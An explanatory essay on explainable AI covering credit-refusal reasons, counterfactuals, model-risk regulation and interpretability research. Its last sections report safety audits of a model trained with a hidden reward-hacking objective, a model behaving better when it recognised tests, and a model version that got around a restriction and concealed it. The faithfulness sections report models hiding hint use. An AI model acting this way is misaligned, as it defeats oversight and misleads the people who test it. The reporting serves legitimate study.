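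The reasons depend on the reference applicant. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has a high income and no missed payment, and who scores 700. Her income now lowers her score by 80 or 120 points, for an average contribution of −100, and the missed payment lowers it by 40 or 80, for an average of −60. The main reason for her low score has changed from the missed payment to her income, although the model, the applicant and the refusal are the same.

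Both calculations are correct. Asking why someone scored 540 means asking why she didn't get some other score, and that other score depends on the reference. Even with an interpretable model such as a points table, a lender has to decide what counts as a normal number of points before it can name the fact that lowered an applicant's score most.

A law that requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal is therefore incomplete until someone chooses whom to compare the applicant with. The official commentary on the American rule, Regulation B, limits this choice but doesn't settle it. It allows a lender to compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, with all applicants, or by any other method that produces substantially similar results. This rules out arbitrary comparisons, but two lenders with identical models could still lawfully give the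 same applicant different reasons.

The choice of comparison hardly matters when there are only two facts, because a notice can list both. With thirty facts and room for about four, the comparison can determine whether a fact appears in the notice, and a lender could pick the one that produces the least embarrassing list. A simple remedy would be to name the comparison in the notice, for example "compared with applicants we narrowly accepted".

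SHAP usually averages over a sample of past cases, called the background data, which data scientists choose instead of a single reference person. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at thirty features, so the software usually has to estimate the result. Some combinations describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of employment, and the model's scores for them mean little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) list this problem among SHAP's known weaknesses in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, and add that an adversary can manipulate SHAP's results.

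### Searching for the nearest acceptance

A counterfactual explanation includes the cut-off that an attribution leaves out. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who had argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, proposed the method with Chris Russell in 2017. The software alters the applicant's data in many ways, keeps the versions that the model would accept, and looks for the one closest to the original:

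$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge t$$

The applicant's data are *x*, the altered data are *x′*, *f* is the model's score, *t* is the cut-off and *d* measures distance. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), most methods search by rules of thumb and return a close alternative that is not necessarily the closest.

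The distance measure has to compare different kinds of changes on one scale. The refused applicant could have been accepted with an average income or without the missed payment. Which change is smaller depends on how much extra income the developer treats as equal to one missed payment, and facts about credit don't determine that amount. The choice of distance measure therefore affects a counterfactual explanation much as the choice of reference affects an attribution.

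The search produces impossible advice because a small change in the data can be impossible for a person to make. Deleting a missed payment alters one number, but the applicant cannot go back and pay on time. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an explanation that an applicant would have got the credit at age 50 or younger. Developers can prevent this by marking some features as fixed and letting others change in only one direction, so that the search considers only steps such as cancelling a credit card. But they have to think of every restriction in advance.

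Once the search is restricted to realistic changes, it may find none that would reverse the decision. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, turned seven real sets of rules into programs, including three that decide eligibility for American benefits, and checked every possible combination of facts. Among benefit refusals with more than one independent ground, no realistic change could reverse 45% for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. These figures count possible cases, so the shares among real applicants could be quite different. An honest explanation for people in this position would be that no change within their reach would help.

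Advice can fail even when a person is able to follow it. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars a year and has 4,000 dollars in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to 14,000 dollars. She increases her income, saves 5,000 dollars a year and reapplies at 34. She assumes that a balance above 14,000 dollars would be at least as good, and that the advice still holds now that she is older and earns more.

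Both assumptions are safe if the model is simple. But a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, can have an irregular boundary between acceptance and refusal, so a slightly higher balance or age could get her refused again. She can't tell from the explanation which kind of model the bank uses.

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card stating how far people can rely on the advice. In their example, which uses a simple decision tree and German credit data, the applicant learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would win approval. From the card, she also learns that any larger amount would work as long as she does not open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that changing jobs might. This is much more useful than the counterfactual alone. But the card describes the model at the time of the refusal, so she could still be refused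 if the bank replaces the model while she saves.

### Different methods, different reasons

The choice of method also affects the explanation. For the refused applicant, SHAP with the average-income reference puts the missed payment first, while a counterfactual search limited to things she can change would mention only her income. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six post-hoc methods on four datasets, checking whether they picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way to decide which explanation to believe.

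In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to find out which methods come closest to meeting the Act's requirements. They took ten methods that work with any type of model and rated each from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. They then weighted the ratings by how strongly they thought each article of the Act requires the property.

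For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that almost guarantees the decision, scored 0.68. DiCE, a counterfactual method, comes to 0.67 under the same formula. Most of the points it lost were for stability, because it can return a different counterfactual each time it runs. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one applicant, comes to 0.40.

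These scores are judgements drawn from the literature. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised every one. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's rating also looks generous. SHAP received full marks for avoiding false and missing reasons, although Günther and colleagues cite results showing that SHAP values can be uninformative about complex models. It received 4 out of 5 for stability with a fixed model and input, even though changing the reference reversed the order of the applicant's reasons under those conditions. The ranking is therefore more useful for ruling out weak methods than for certifying the best one. It also has no criterion for whether the recipient could act on the explanation or use it to challenge the decision.

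### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

An applicant who is refused a loan may accept that the bank judged her correctly and want to know how to qualify next time, or she may believe that she would have repaid the loan and want the bank to reverse its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the popular explanation methods were built to show applicants how to qualify next time and offer little help with getting a decision reversed.

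Their argument starts from how an explanation might expose a mistake. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This defies common sense, so she tells the bank that its model must be faulty. She may be right, but LIME describes how the model behaves for a range of people similar to her, and the model can be wrong about some of them and still decide her case correctly. Almost every model makes some errors, so the bank can admit the fault and still refuse the loan.

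Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this result for three methods:

- A counterfactual may reveal that an almost identical applicant would have been accepted. If such similar people ought to get the same decision, the model is wrong about someone in the neighbourhood, but possibly about the other person.
- An anchor may reveal that the model treats some fact as decisive when common sense says the opposite. This too shows only a wrong decision somewhere nearby.
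- LIME can reveal even less, namely that the model's estimated probability is off for someone nearby. The error may be too small to change anybody's decision.

All this depends on the applicant's intuition being correct, and it may be wrong. For example, a lender may properly accept an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reports a related objection by Grote and Paulo that interpreting counterfactual explanations takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field that laypeople can't be expected to have.

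Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards. The most practical is evidence that the data was wrong. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the model's score for the applicant's true record is 620, and the lender has to accept her or reject its own model's score. To show this, she needs to see the data the lender used and have the model rerun on corrected data. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a legal right of this kind. People could test a decision with changed inputs and use the result in an appeal, without seeing inside the model.

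A second kind of evidence comes from other models that the bank could just as well have used. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting numbers, and different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains a hundred such models, and 30 accept the applicant while 70 refuse her. If she deserves the loan, 70 are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are, so a model drawn at random from this group has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. But the applicant can't produce this evidence herself, and a bank may reply that 30% is not enough to overturn a refusal.

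The third kind is information that the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces dated drafts of her essay. Similarly, a loan applicant might bring a signed contract for a better job. This evidence can change a decision even when the model made the best possible use of its data, but only if someone at the bank has the authority to consider it.

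Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately accept the bank's standards, which makes sense in a negotiation but leaves out applicants who object to the standards themselves. Ordinary explanations can help these applicants more. Górski points out that an explanation showing that age counted against someone could support a discrimination claim, without the claimant having to prove the model's prediction wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for mistaken predictions but is too strong for decisions made on unlawful grounds.

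Górski nonetheless argues that technical explanations for consumers often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally meets its duty while the applicant learns nothing she can use. He thinks the right to explanation should include a legal justification, meaning reasons that would support the decision under legal and social norms, regardless of how the model worked internally. Kate Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people a similar justification. But a bank could write a sound justification for a refusal that its model based on something else, so it would also have to explain accurately what the model based the refusal on.

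### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can write fluent explanations of decisions that other software made. Arunkumar V tested this with 141,750 explanations by 20 models. Each model received a refused request and the rules that led to the refusal, and had to explain the outcome.

In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit of 100,000 dollars and already owned a suitable home. Under the rules, either fact was enough for a refusal. The explanation generated by Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correctly gave the high assets as a reason and cited the right regulation, but it did not mention the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

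Arunkumar V tested whether changing the facts cited in each explanation could reverse the decision. For refusals with several grounds, the strongest commercial models passed in 92% to 99% of cases, while the weakest of the 20 models passed in 23%. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their pass rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. But with four or more independent grounds, six of the nine sets of results from reasoning models fell below 80%. These figures are upper limits, because an explanation could pass by citing the right facts without saying what to do about them.

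Some explanations would leave people refused again even if they acted on them. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was almost no better than chance at finding these explanations, but asking a strong language model whether acting on the explanation would work did find them. Instructing the explaining model to list every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve. An organisation that uses a language model to write refusal letters could add both this instruction and the language model check cheaply.

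The models in this experiment could read the rules, but when a language model makes the decision itself, there is no list of rules to read. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. It also warns that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that models may give misleading reasons because these please the user.

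Researchers are still testing whether written reasons are faithful to how a model decides. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models had to predict how a language model would behave, with and without its explanation. The explanations improved predictions for every model in the study and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong ones. They must therefore contain information about how the models decide, though most of the wrong predictions remained wrong.

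In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influences their answers. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old. The equivalent in a loan file would be a branch employee's stray remark that changes the decision but never appears in the reasons.

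Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons small open models gave for rejecting possible answers to quiz questions. The models chose between answers and said what information was missing from the description of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that information and asked again. For comparison, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same description.

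In the main test with three models, the missing fact changed the model's choice to the rejected answer more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Where only one of the two had this effect, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often. The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. In about 32% of specific rejections, the supposedly missing information was already in the description. A loan applicant in that position would be told that she had given no proof of employment when the proof was in her file.

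Larger models do not clearly give more faithful explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size made little consistent difference beyond a modest level of ability. It notes that in 2025 Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness improved with size, while Matton and colleagues found that it declined. The studies used different tests, which may explain some of the conflict.

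On this evidence, a language model's explanation of its own decision can suggest reasons to investigate, but a bank could not safely present it as an accurate statement of the reasons for a refusal. The bank could at least test the explanation by changing the cited fact in the application and running the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the stated reason may be incomplete or false.

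### What affected people want to know

All these methods explain how a model's inputs led to its output. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) investigated what people with little knowledge of AI would choose to ask. They interviewed 24 people in Austria, each about either an algorithm that scored job-seekers' chances of finding work but was never put into regular use, or a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. The participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers.

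Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system, and could first question a researcher for two periods of 15 minutes. In the second period, the researcher handed out a list of questions that AI practitioners commonly ask. Schmude and colleagues sorted the participants' questions into four groups:

| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 69 | Why does anyone want this system, and who is responsible for it? |
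| Use | 89 | How does it fit into existing procedures, and can someone correct it? |
| Data | 43 | Where do the data come from, and are they safe? |
| Technical details | 187 | Which features does it use, and what mistakes does it make? |

Participants asked many of the technical questions, and most of the questions about data, only after they had seen the list, so the method partly explains the large number of technical questions. They asked about context and use more readily. Participants who thought a system was risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, and those who thought it was safe asked how it worked. One job-seeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" and wanted to see her results if the system analysed her.

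Questions about input features were an exception to this pattern. People asked 31 of them, mostly without prompting, and 28 were about the employment algorithm. People apparently want to know which facts a system uses to rank them, and an attribution roughly provides that. They also want to know why the system uses those facts, which the organisation has to explain.

By the end of the study, four participants reported better understanding and six reported worse, while nine had become more confident in their vote. One said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." A lower rating can therefore reflect learning, so a bank that asks customers whether they understood its explanation may get a misleading answer. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), gave 30 people an account of the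 employment algorithm as text, as a conversation or in interactive form. Afterwards, participants could discuss whether the algorithm was fair, but the quality of their arguments varied with how well they had understood it.

The participants in the 2024 study were judging a system in general, and none of them had just received a refusal. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, came closer to that situation with invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, froze a bank account, or denied a driver the cheapest insurance. They compared four styles of explanation:

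- how strongly each input had counted for or against the person, as in a feature attribution;
- how much each input would have had to differ to change the result, as in a counterfactual explanation;
- a similar past case;
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation.

In the larger of two online experiments, 325 people in Britain, in five groups of 65, each read 12 cases. Each group saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. Participants rated whether they understood the decision, whether it used appropriate factors, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style of explanation made little difference. The only statistically significant effects were on ratings of the appropriateness of the factors and, barely, on ratings of the fairness of the process in loan cases.

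In the second experiment, 65 participants saw the same person refused by four lenders or four insurers, each with a different style of explanation. When participants could compare the styles, style did affect how they rated the process and the factors in both settings and, in the loan cases, whether they thought the outcome was deserved. Explanations that cited a similar past case were rated worst. In the interviews that preceded these experiments, several people had objected that one stranger's default proved nothing about the applicant.

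Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and focus on the case instead. People may also have firm views about which facts a lender should use, and every style in the experiment presented the same facts. The first experiment is probably the better guide to how refused applicants would react, because most of them receive a single explanation. However, neither experiment involved real decisions or anyone's own money.

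The 19 people interviewed did care whether an explanation showed what could change the outcome. One approved of a refusal that mentioned a smaller loan or a higher income, saying the lender should "reject him, but give him alternatives". Others thought an outcome was undeserved if it depended on something the person could not control, such as gender or place of birth. If firm views about the inputs explain the results, a lender that wants its refusals to seem fair would gain more by dropping a factor people object to than by rewording its letters.

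## Understanding the whole model: engineers, validators and researchers

An explanation of one refusal covers only that loan applicant's case. The bank's data scientist needs to know how the model treats everyone who might apply, including people whose combination of facts never appeared in the training data. So do the employee who must approve the model before the bank uses it and a researcher who studies models of that type. All three want a global explanation, but for different purposes.

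An engineer looks for faults to fix, so a rough explanation is good enough if it leads her to a fault she can confirm in some other way. A validator checks a model that somebody else built and has to defend his approval to a supervisor, so a merely suggestive explanation may mislead him without anyone noticing. A researcher wants a claim about how models work that others can test and that holds beyond one bank's system.

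### What engineers do with explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, report interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. (Umang Bhatt also led the workshop with policymakers and lawyers described earlier, but this is a separate study.) About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They described four needs:

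- **Debugging:** why the model does badly on certain inputs, and which features it could do without.
- **Monitoring:** whether the data have drifted since launch, and whether the drift affects features that matter to the model.
- **Transparency:** what to tell customers who complain or whom the company turns down, and how to comply with regulations.
- **Audit:** in finance, how to get the model through a review by the internal risk and legal teams.

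Fiddler Labs, which sells tools for explaining and monitoring models, led these interviews, and one of the questions was whether explainability would help. The list is a good guide to data scientists' problems but may overstate how much they wanted explanations to solve them.

The other thirty or so interviewees described what their organisations had deployed. The most common method was feature attribution, usually with Shapley values, and the typical reader was an engineer checking a model before launch. Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses, of which five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators, and none served the people the systems made decisions about.

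Nobody reported deploying a global method, although some had studied them in research. Debugging and monitoring concern the whole model, but engineers seem to have pieced together a general picture from local explanations, by checking whether the most important features in a number of cases made sense. The researchers also chose to focus on local methods, so they may have heard less about simple global tools, such as a ranking of features across all cases.

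The organisations kept explanations in-house partly because the explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in the data. An engineer can investigate such a conflict, but a customer would just receive a bizarre explanation. Some explanations were also too slow to compute while a customer waited, and others risked revealing private data.

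Later studies found that even engineers' use of explanation methods was patchy. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports 42 interviews in which only one practitioner described using these methods in production to increase trust. Several others distrusted the tools, and two noticed that explanations seemed to get worse as models gained features or parameters.

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel. None of the organisations explicitly reported using explainability algorithms. Engineers picked a few readers and checked their recommendations by hand, and three organisations had internal dashboards for discussing the system with editors. Poor data infrastructure and small teams were more pressing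 problems than explainability. One interviewee thought that his organisation's engineers "probably use everything", so some individual use may be unrecorded.

One case from these interviews suggests why engineers might not miss the algorithms much. A recommender had linked an article about arson attacks at a synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors said the link might be inappropriate. A feature attribution could have identified the words that connected the two articles, but recognizing the problem required an editor's judgment.

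Engineers in finance have less choice about whether to provide explanations. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners and surveyed 50 more for *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*. Two interviewees who worked on financial fraud rated explainability as critically important, because a company must be able to justify to regulators why it froze a transaction. In other fields, developers used explanations to diagnose obvious mistakes, such as irrelevant search results.

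Wang and colleagues also think practitioners now care as much about users' trust as about debugging, which would be a change since 2020. Survey respondents agreed with a statement to this effect, rating it 4.18 out of 5 on average. But the statement combined several claims, and half the respondents had no more than three years' experience, so few could have compared the present with 2020 from memory.

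Engineers who use explanations tend to like them without being able to say whether they are right. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44% said that explanations had helped significantly and 32% moderately. But 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented. By contrast, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) found that 73% of 15 practitioners and researchers in language technology had low satisfaction with current methods. Both samples are small. An engineer can still reasonably use a tool she can't verify, as long as she treats its output as a hint and checks it against the data.

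### A model that people can read

People do not agree on what a global explanation should contain. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to explain an image model under various policies. For the global explanation, most gave technical details of training and evaluation, such as accuracy statistics and the make-up of the training data. These details help a reader judge how well a model works, but they don't explain how it gets from input to output.

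An interpretable model can supply the missing part. The points table described earlier is the simplest kind. A generalised additive model (GAM) is more flexible, because it replaces the fixed points for each feature with a curve. For a lender that wants to predict repayment, the formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the applicant repays. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which rises as *p* rises but has no upper or lower limit. The baseline is *β*₀, and each *f* is a curve that training fits to one feature, such as income.

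Suppose the baseline is 2.0. The refused applicant's low income contributes −0.6, her missed payment −0.9 and her two years at her address −0.1. The total is 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance of repayment. If the bank requires 75%, it refuses her. Without the missed payment, the curve for missed payments would contribute +0.3, the total would be 1.6 and the probability 83%, so the bank would accept her. These numbers are the model's own calculation, so the bank needs no post-hoc method.

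To inspect the whole model, a reader goes through the curves one at a time, each plotted with the feature's value along the bottom and its contribution up the side. She first checks that the curve runs in the expected direction. More missed payments, for example, should lower the total. Then she looks for jumps and spikes, and checks how many past cases each stretch of the curve is based on, because a curve fitted to a handful of people means little. She also compares the ranges the curves cover. A feature whose contribution runs from −2 to 2 matters far more than one that stays between −0.1 and 0.1, even if the software draws both charts at the same size.

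In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model of pneumonia patients in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The model had learned this because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. Using the model to decide whom to treat at home would have endangered these patients. Doctors could see the pattern in the additive model and correct it, but a black box trained on the same records could have learned it without anyone noticing.

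An additive model with one curve per feature cannot represent cases where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the earlier scoring example, a missed payment lowered the score by 80 points for someone with a low income but by only 40 for someone with a high one. Separate curves for income and missed payments cannot reproduce this, because the missed-payment curve takes the same number of points from everyone. Developers can add a term for a pair of features, which a reader inspects as a coloured grid. But thirty features form 435 pairs, and a model that includes many of them is no longer easy to read. Data scientists who tried *Gamut*, an experimental tool for exploring additive models, often had to balance simplicity against completeness in this way.

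Additive models are also much better suited to tables of data than to photographs or text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. They still have many official and commercial uses, and Amsterdam chose one for its welfare checks.

### Whether data scientists notice what the charts reveal

A spike in a curve is useful only if the reader becomes suspicious of it. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists at a large technology company would. They altered American census data by replacing the ages of 10% of the people who earned more than 50,000 dollars with the average age, 38. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the model's predictions spike at 38.

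Kaur and colleagues had eleven data scientists explore a dataset with either charts of an additive model or SHAP charts of a more complex model that was about equally accurate. When asked about age and income, only four expressed confusion or suspicion about a spike in the chart. One participant looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

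The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them doctored charts that showed the least important features as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicion, and they rated it about as ready for deployment as the other participants did. Participants who had the additive model's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than those who had SHAP charts.

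People may be more careful with a model that their employer depends on than in an exercise that pays 20 dollars. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that people will inspect a model properly just because it is interpretable. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and freely available. A bank could run the same test on its own staff by planting a fault in a copy of a model and seeing who finds it.

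### How a bank checks a model before using it

Banks do not leave the decision to the engineers who built the model. Regulators expect people who are independent enough to be objective, and senior enough to force changes, to challenge it. In the United States, the guidance in force is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 together with two other banking regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, which interviewees in finance had mentioned to Bhatt and colleagues. The new guidance divides a model review into three parts:

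| Part of the review | Question about a credit model | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Do the design, data and assumptions make sense for predicting repayment? | Records of design choices, comparison with other models, interpretability measures |
| Outcomes analysis | Did borrowers repay as often as the model predicted? | Past predictions set against actual repayments |
| Ongoing monitoring | Does the model still work as applicants and the economy change? | Regular performance reports, with limits that trigger action |

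Only the review of conceptual soundness requires much understanding of how the model works. A validator can compare predictions with repayments without knowing how the model produced them. But a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan will be repaid, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model can also predict well by relying on a pattern that will stop holding, or that would cause harm if anyone acted on it, as with the asthma patients. Examining the model's logic can reveal such problems before they show up in the outcomes.

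The American guidance nonetheless sets few expectations for explanation. It mentions interpretability measures only once, saying they may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theory, and offers comparison with other models as an alternative. The guidance is also not binding. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.

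The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, and banks have to work out suitable controls themselves. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information on AI models, including these. For now, a bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would have no specific federal guidance on validating it, but would still have to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons.

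The regulators also rescinded a more explicit document, an OCC handbook booklet on model risk, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) had cited the booklet in *Managing explanations* as requiring banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use.

*Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, reviews model-risk guidelines from five countries and finds that most of them never mention explainability but imply it. Directors are expected under these guidelines to challenge a model and validators to judge its logic, which they can do only if they understand it.

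Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that banking rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Banks have to rate their models by risk, and opacity raises the rating, which brings more demanding checks. Post-hoc methods only partly solve this problem, because there is no accepted measure of whether their explanations are correct.

Models from outside suppliers are harder to understand. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it. Under the American guidance, a supplier may withhold its code and data, but the bank is still expected to understand the model's design and monitor its results.

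As a first step, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest requiring developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. More controversially, they would let banks use some models that fall short of the explainability standard. Such a model would have to clearly and significantly outperform simpler ones, and its shortfall would have to be limited. The bank would also need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic halt in extreme conditions.

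This means accepting test results in place of understanding, which is more reasonable when the results arrive quickly. A bank soon learns whether a fraud alert was right, so it can withdraw a bad model early. With mortgages, it may have made thousands of loans before the fault appears. A waiver from a banking supervisor would also not affect a refused applicant's right to reasons, which comes from other laws.

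Canada has gone further than the United States in writing explainability into its rules. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. Whoever proposes an AI model should consider how much explainability it needs, given its purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers then evaluate whether the outputs are "appropriately explainable" for the intended use. Before launch, the institution reviews the requirements again and gives explanations to the people who need them.

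OSFI added much of this because institutions had asked for more guidance, according to the letter that accompanied its *Guideline E-23*. OSFI's *Backgrounder* stresses that the guideline prohibits no type of model, and an institution can approve one with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them. The word "appropriately" lets each institution set its own standard, so two insurers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But someone will have to write down what level of explanation the model needs, and someone else will have to check it, so a supervisor will be able to question the decision.

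### How researchers look inside a neural network

Researchers who use a model to learn about the world can easily mistake an explanation of the model for a fact about the world. Wang and Ragodos (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, warn that business researchers increasingly treat SHAP and LIME results as evidence about relationships in the data. They tested both methods on simulated data with known relationships. The explanations often looked reasonable on average but could get the direction of a feature's effect or its relative importance wrong, even when the model predicted accurately. Wang and Ragodos recommend checking whether explanations agree across several accurate models, and using them to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

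Other researchers study the models themselves. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out what computation a neural network performs by examining its internal activity. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 19% were about mechanistic interpretability and 18% were about feature attribution.

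The work starts with finding internal features. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. Researchers therefore train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list *h* as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

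$$h\approx \hat h=b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each pattern *d* is a feature, *a* measures how active it is, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the *a* values to zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is most active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas". The label is their interpretation and may be wrong or too narrow.

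The next step is to trace how features combine. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, and a companion paper applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from features, then calculates how much each feature contributes to later ones. The result is an attribution graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the model's next word. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

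The graph comes from a substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by intervening on the original model. In one test, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If it had stayed "Austin", that would have been evidence against the hypothesis.

The same research includes an example of an unfaithful explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path in the graph estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

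Circuit tracing is still far from a global explanation. Each graph covers one prompt, and the researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A general claim about a model's behavior would need many graphs, or a feature tested across many situations.

### Checking language models before release

AI companies have begun to use interpretability methods to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Anthropic has published the most about this. In March 2025, its researchers, led by Samuel Marks, described a practice audit. They had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The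 successful teams also searched the training data and probed the model with unusual prompts, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

In September 2025 the company applied such methods to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. The researchers found internal representations linked to this recognition, suppressed them and ran the tests again. Misbehaviour became somewhat more frequent, which suggests that the original results had made the model look better behaved than it was. Suppressing a representation can also disturb other parts of the computation, so it is uncertain how much of the increase came from reducing the model's recognition of the test. Still, it is hard to think of a purely behavioural test that could have provided this evidence.

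Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. Its researchers studied episodes in which an earlier version had got around a restriction and hidden that it had done so. Features they associated with concealment and manipulation were active in these episodes, sometimes when the model's written output didn't mention such aims. The behaviour had already attracted attention, and the internal evidence helped the researchers interpret it.

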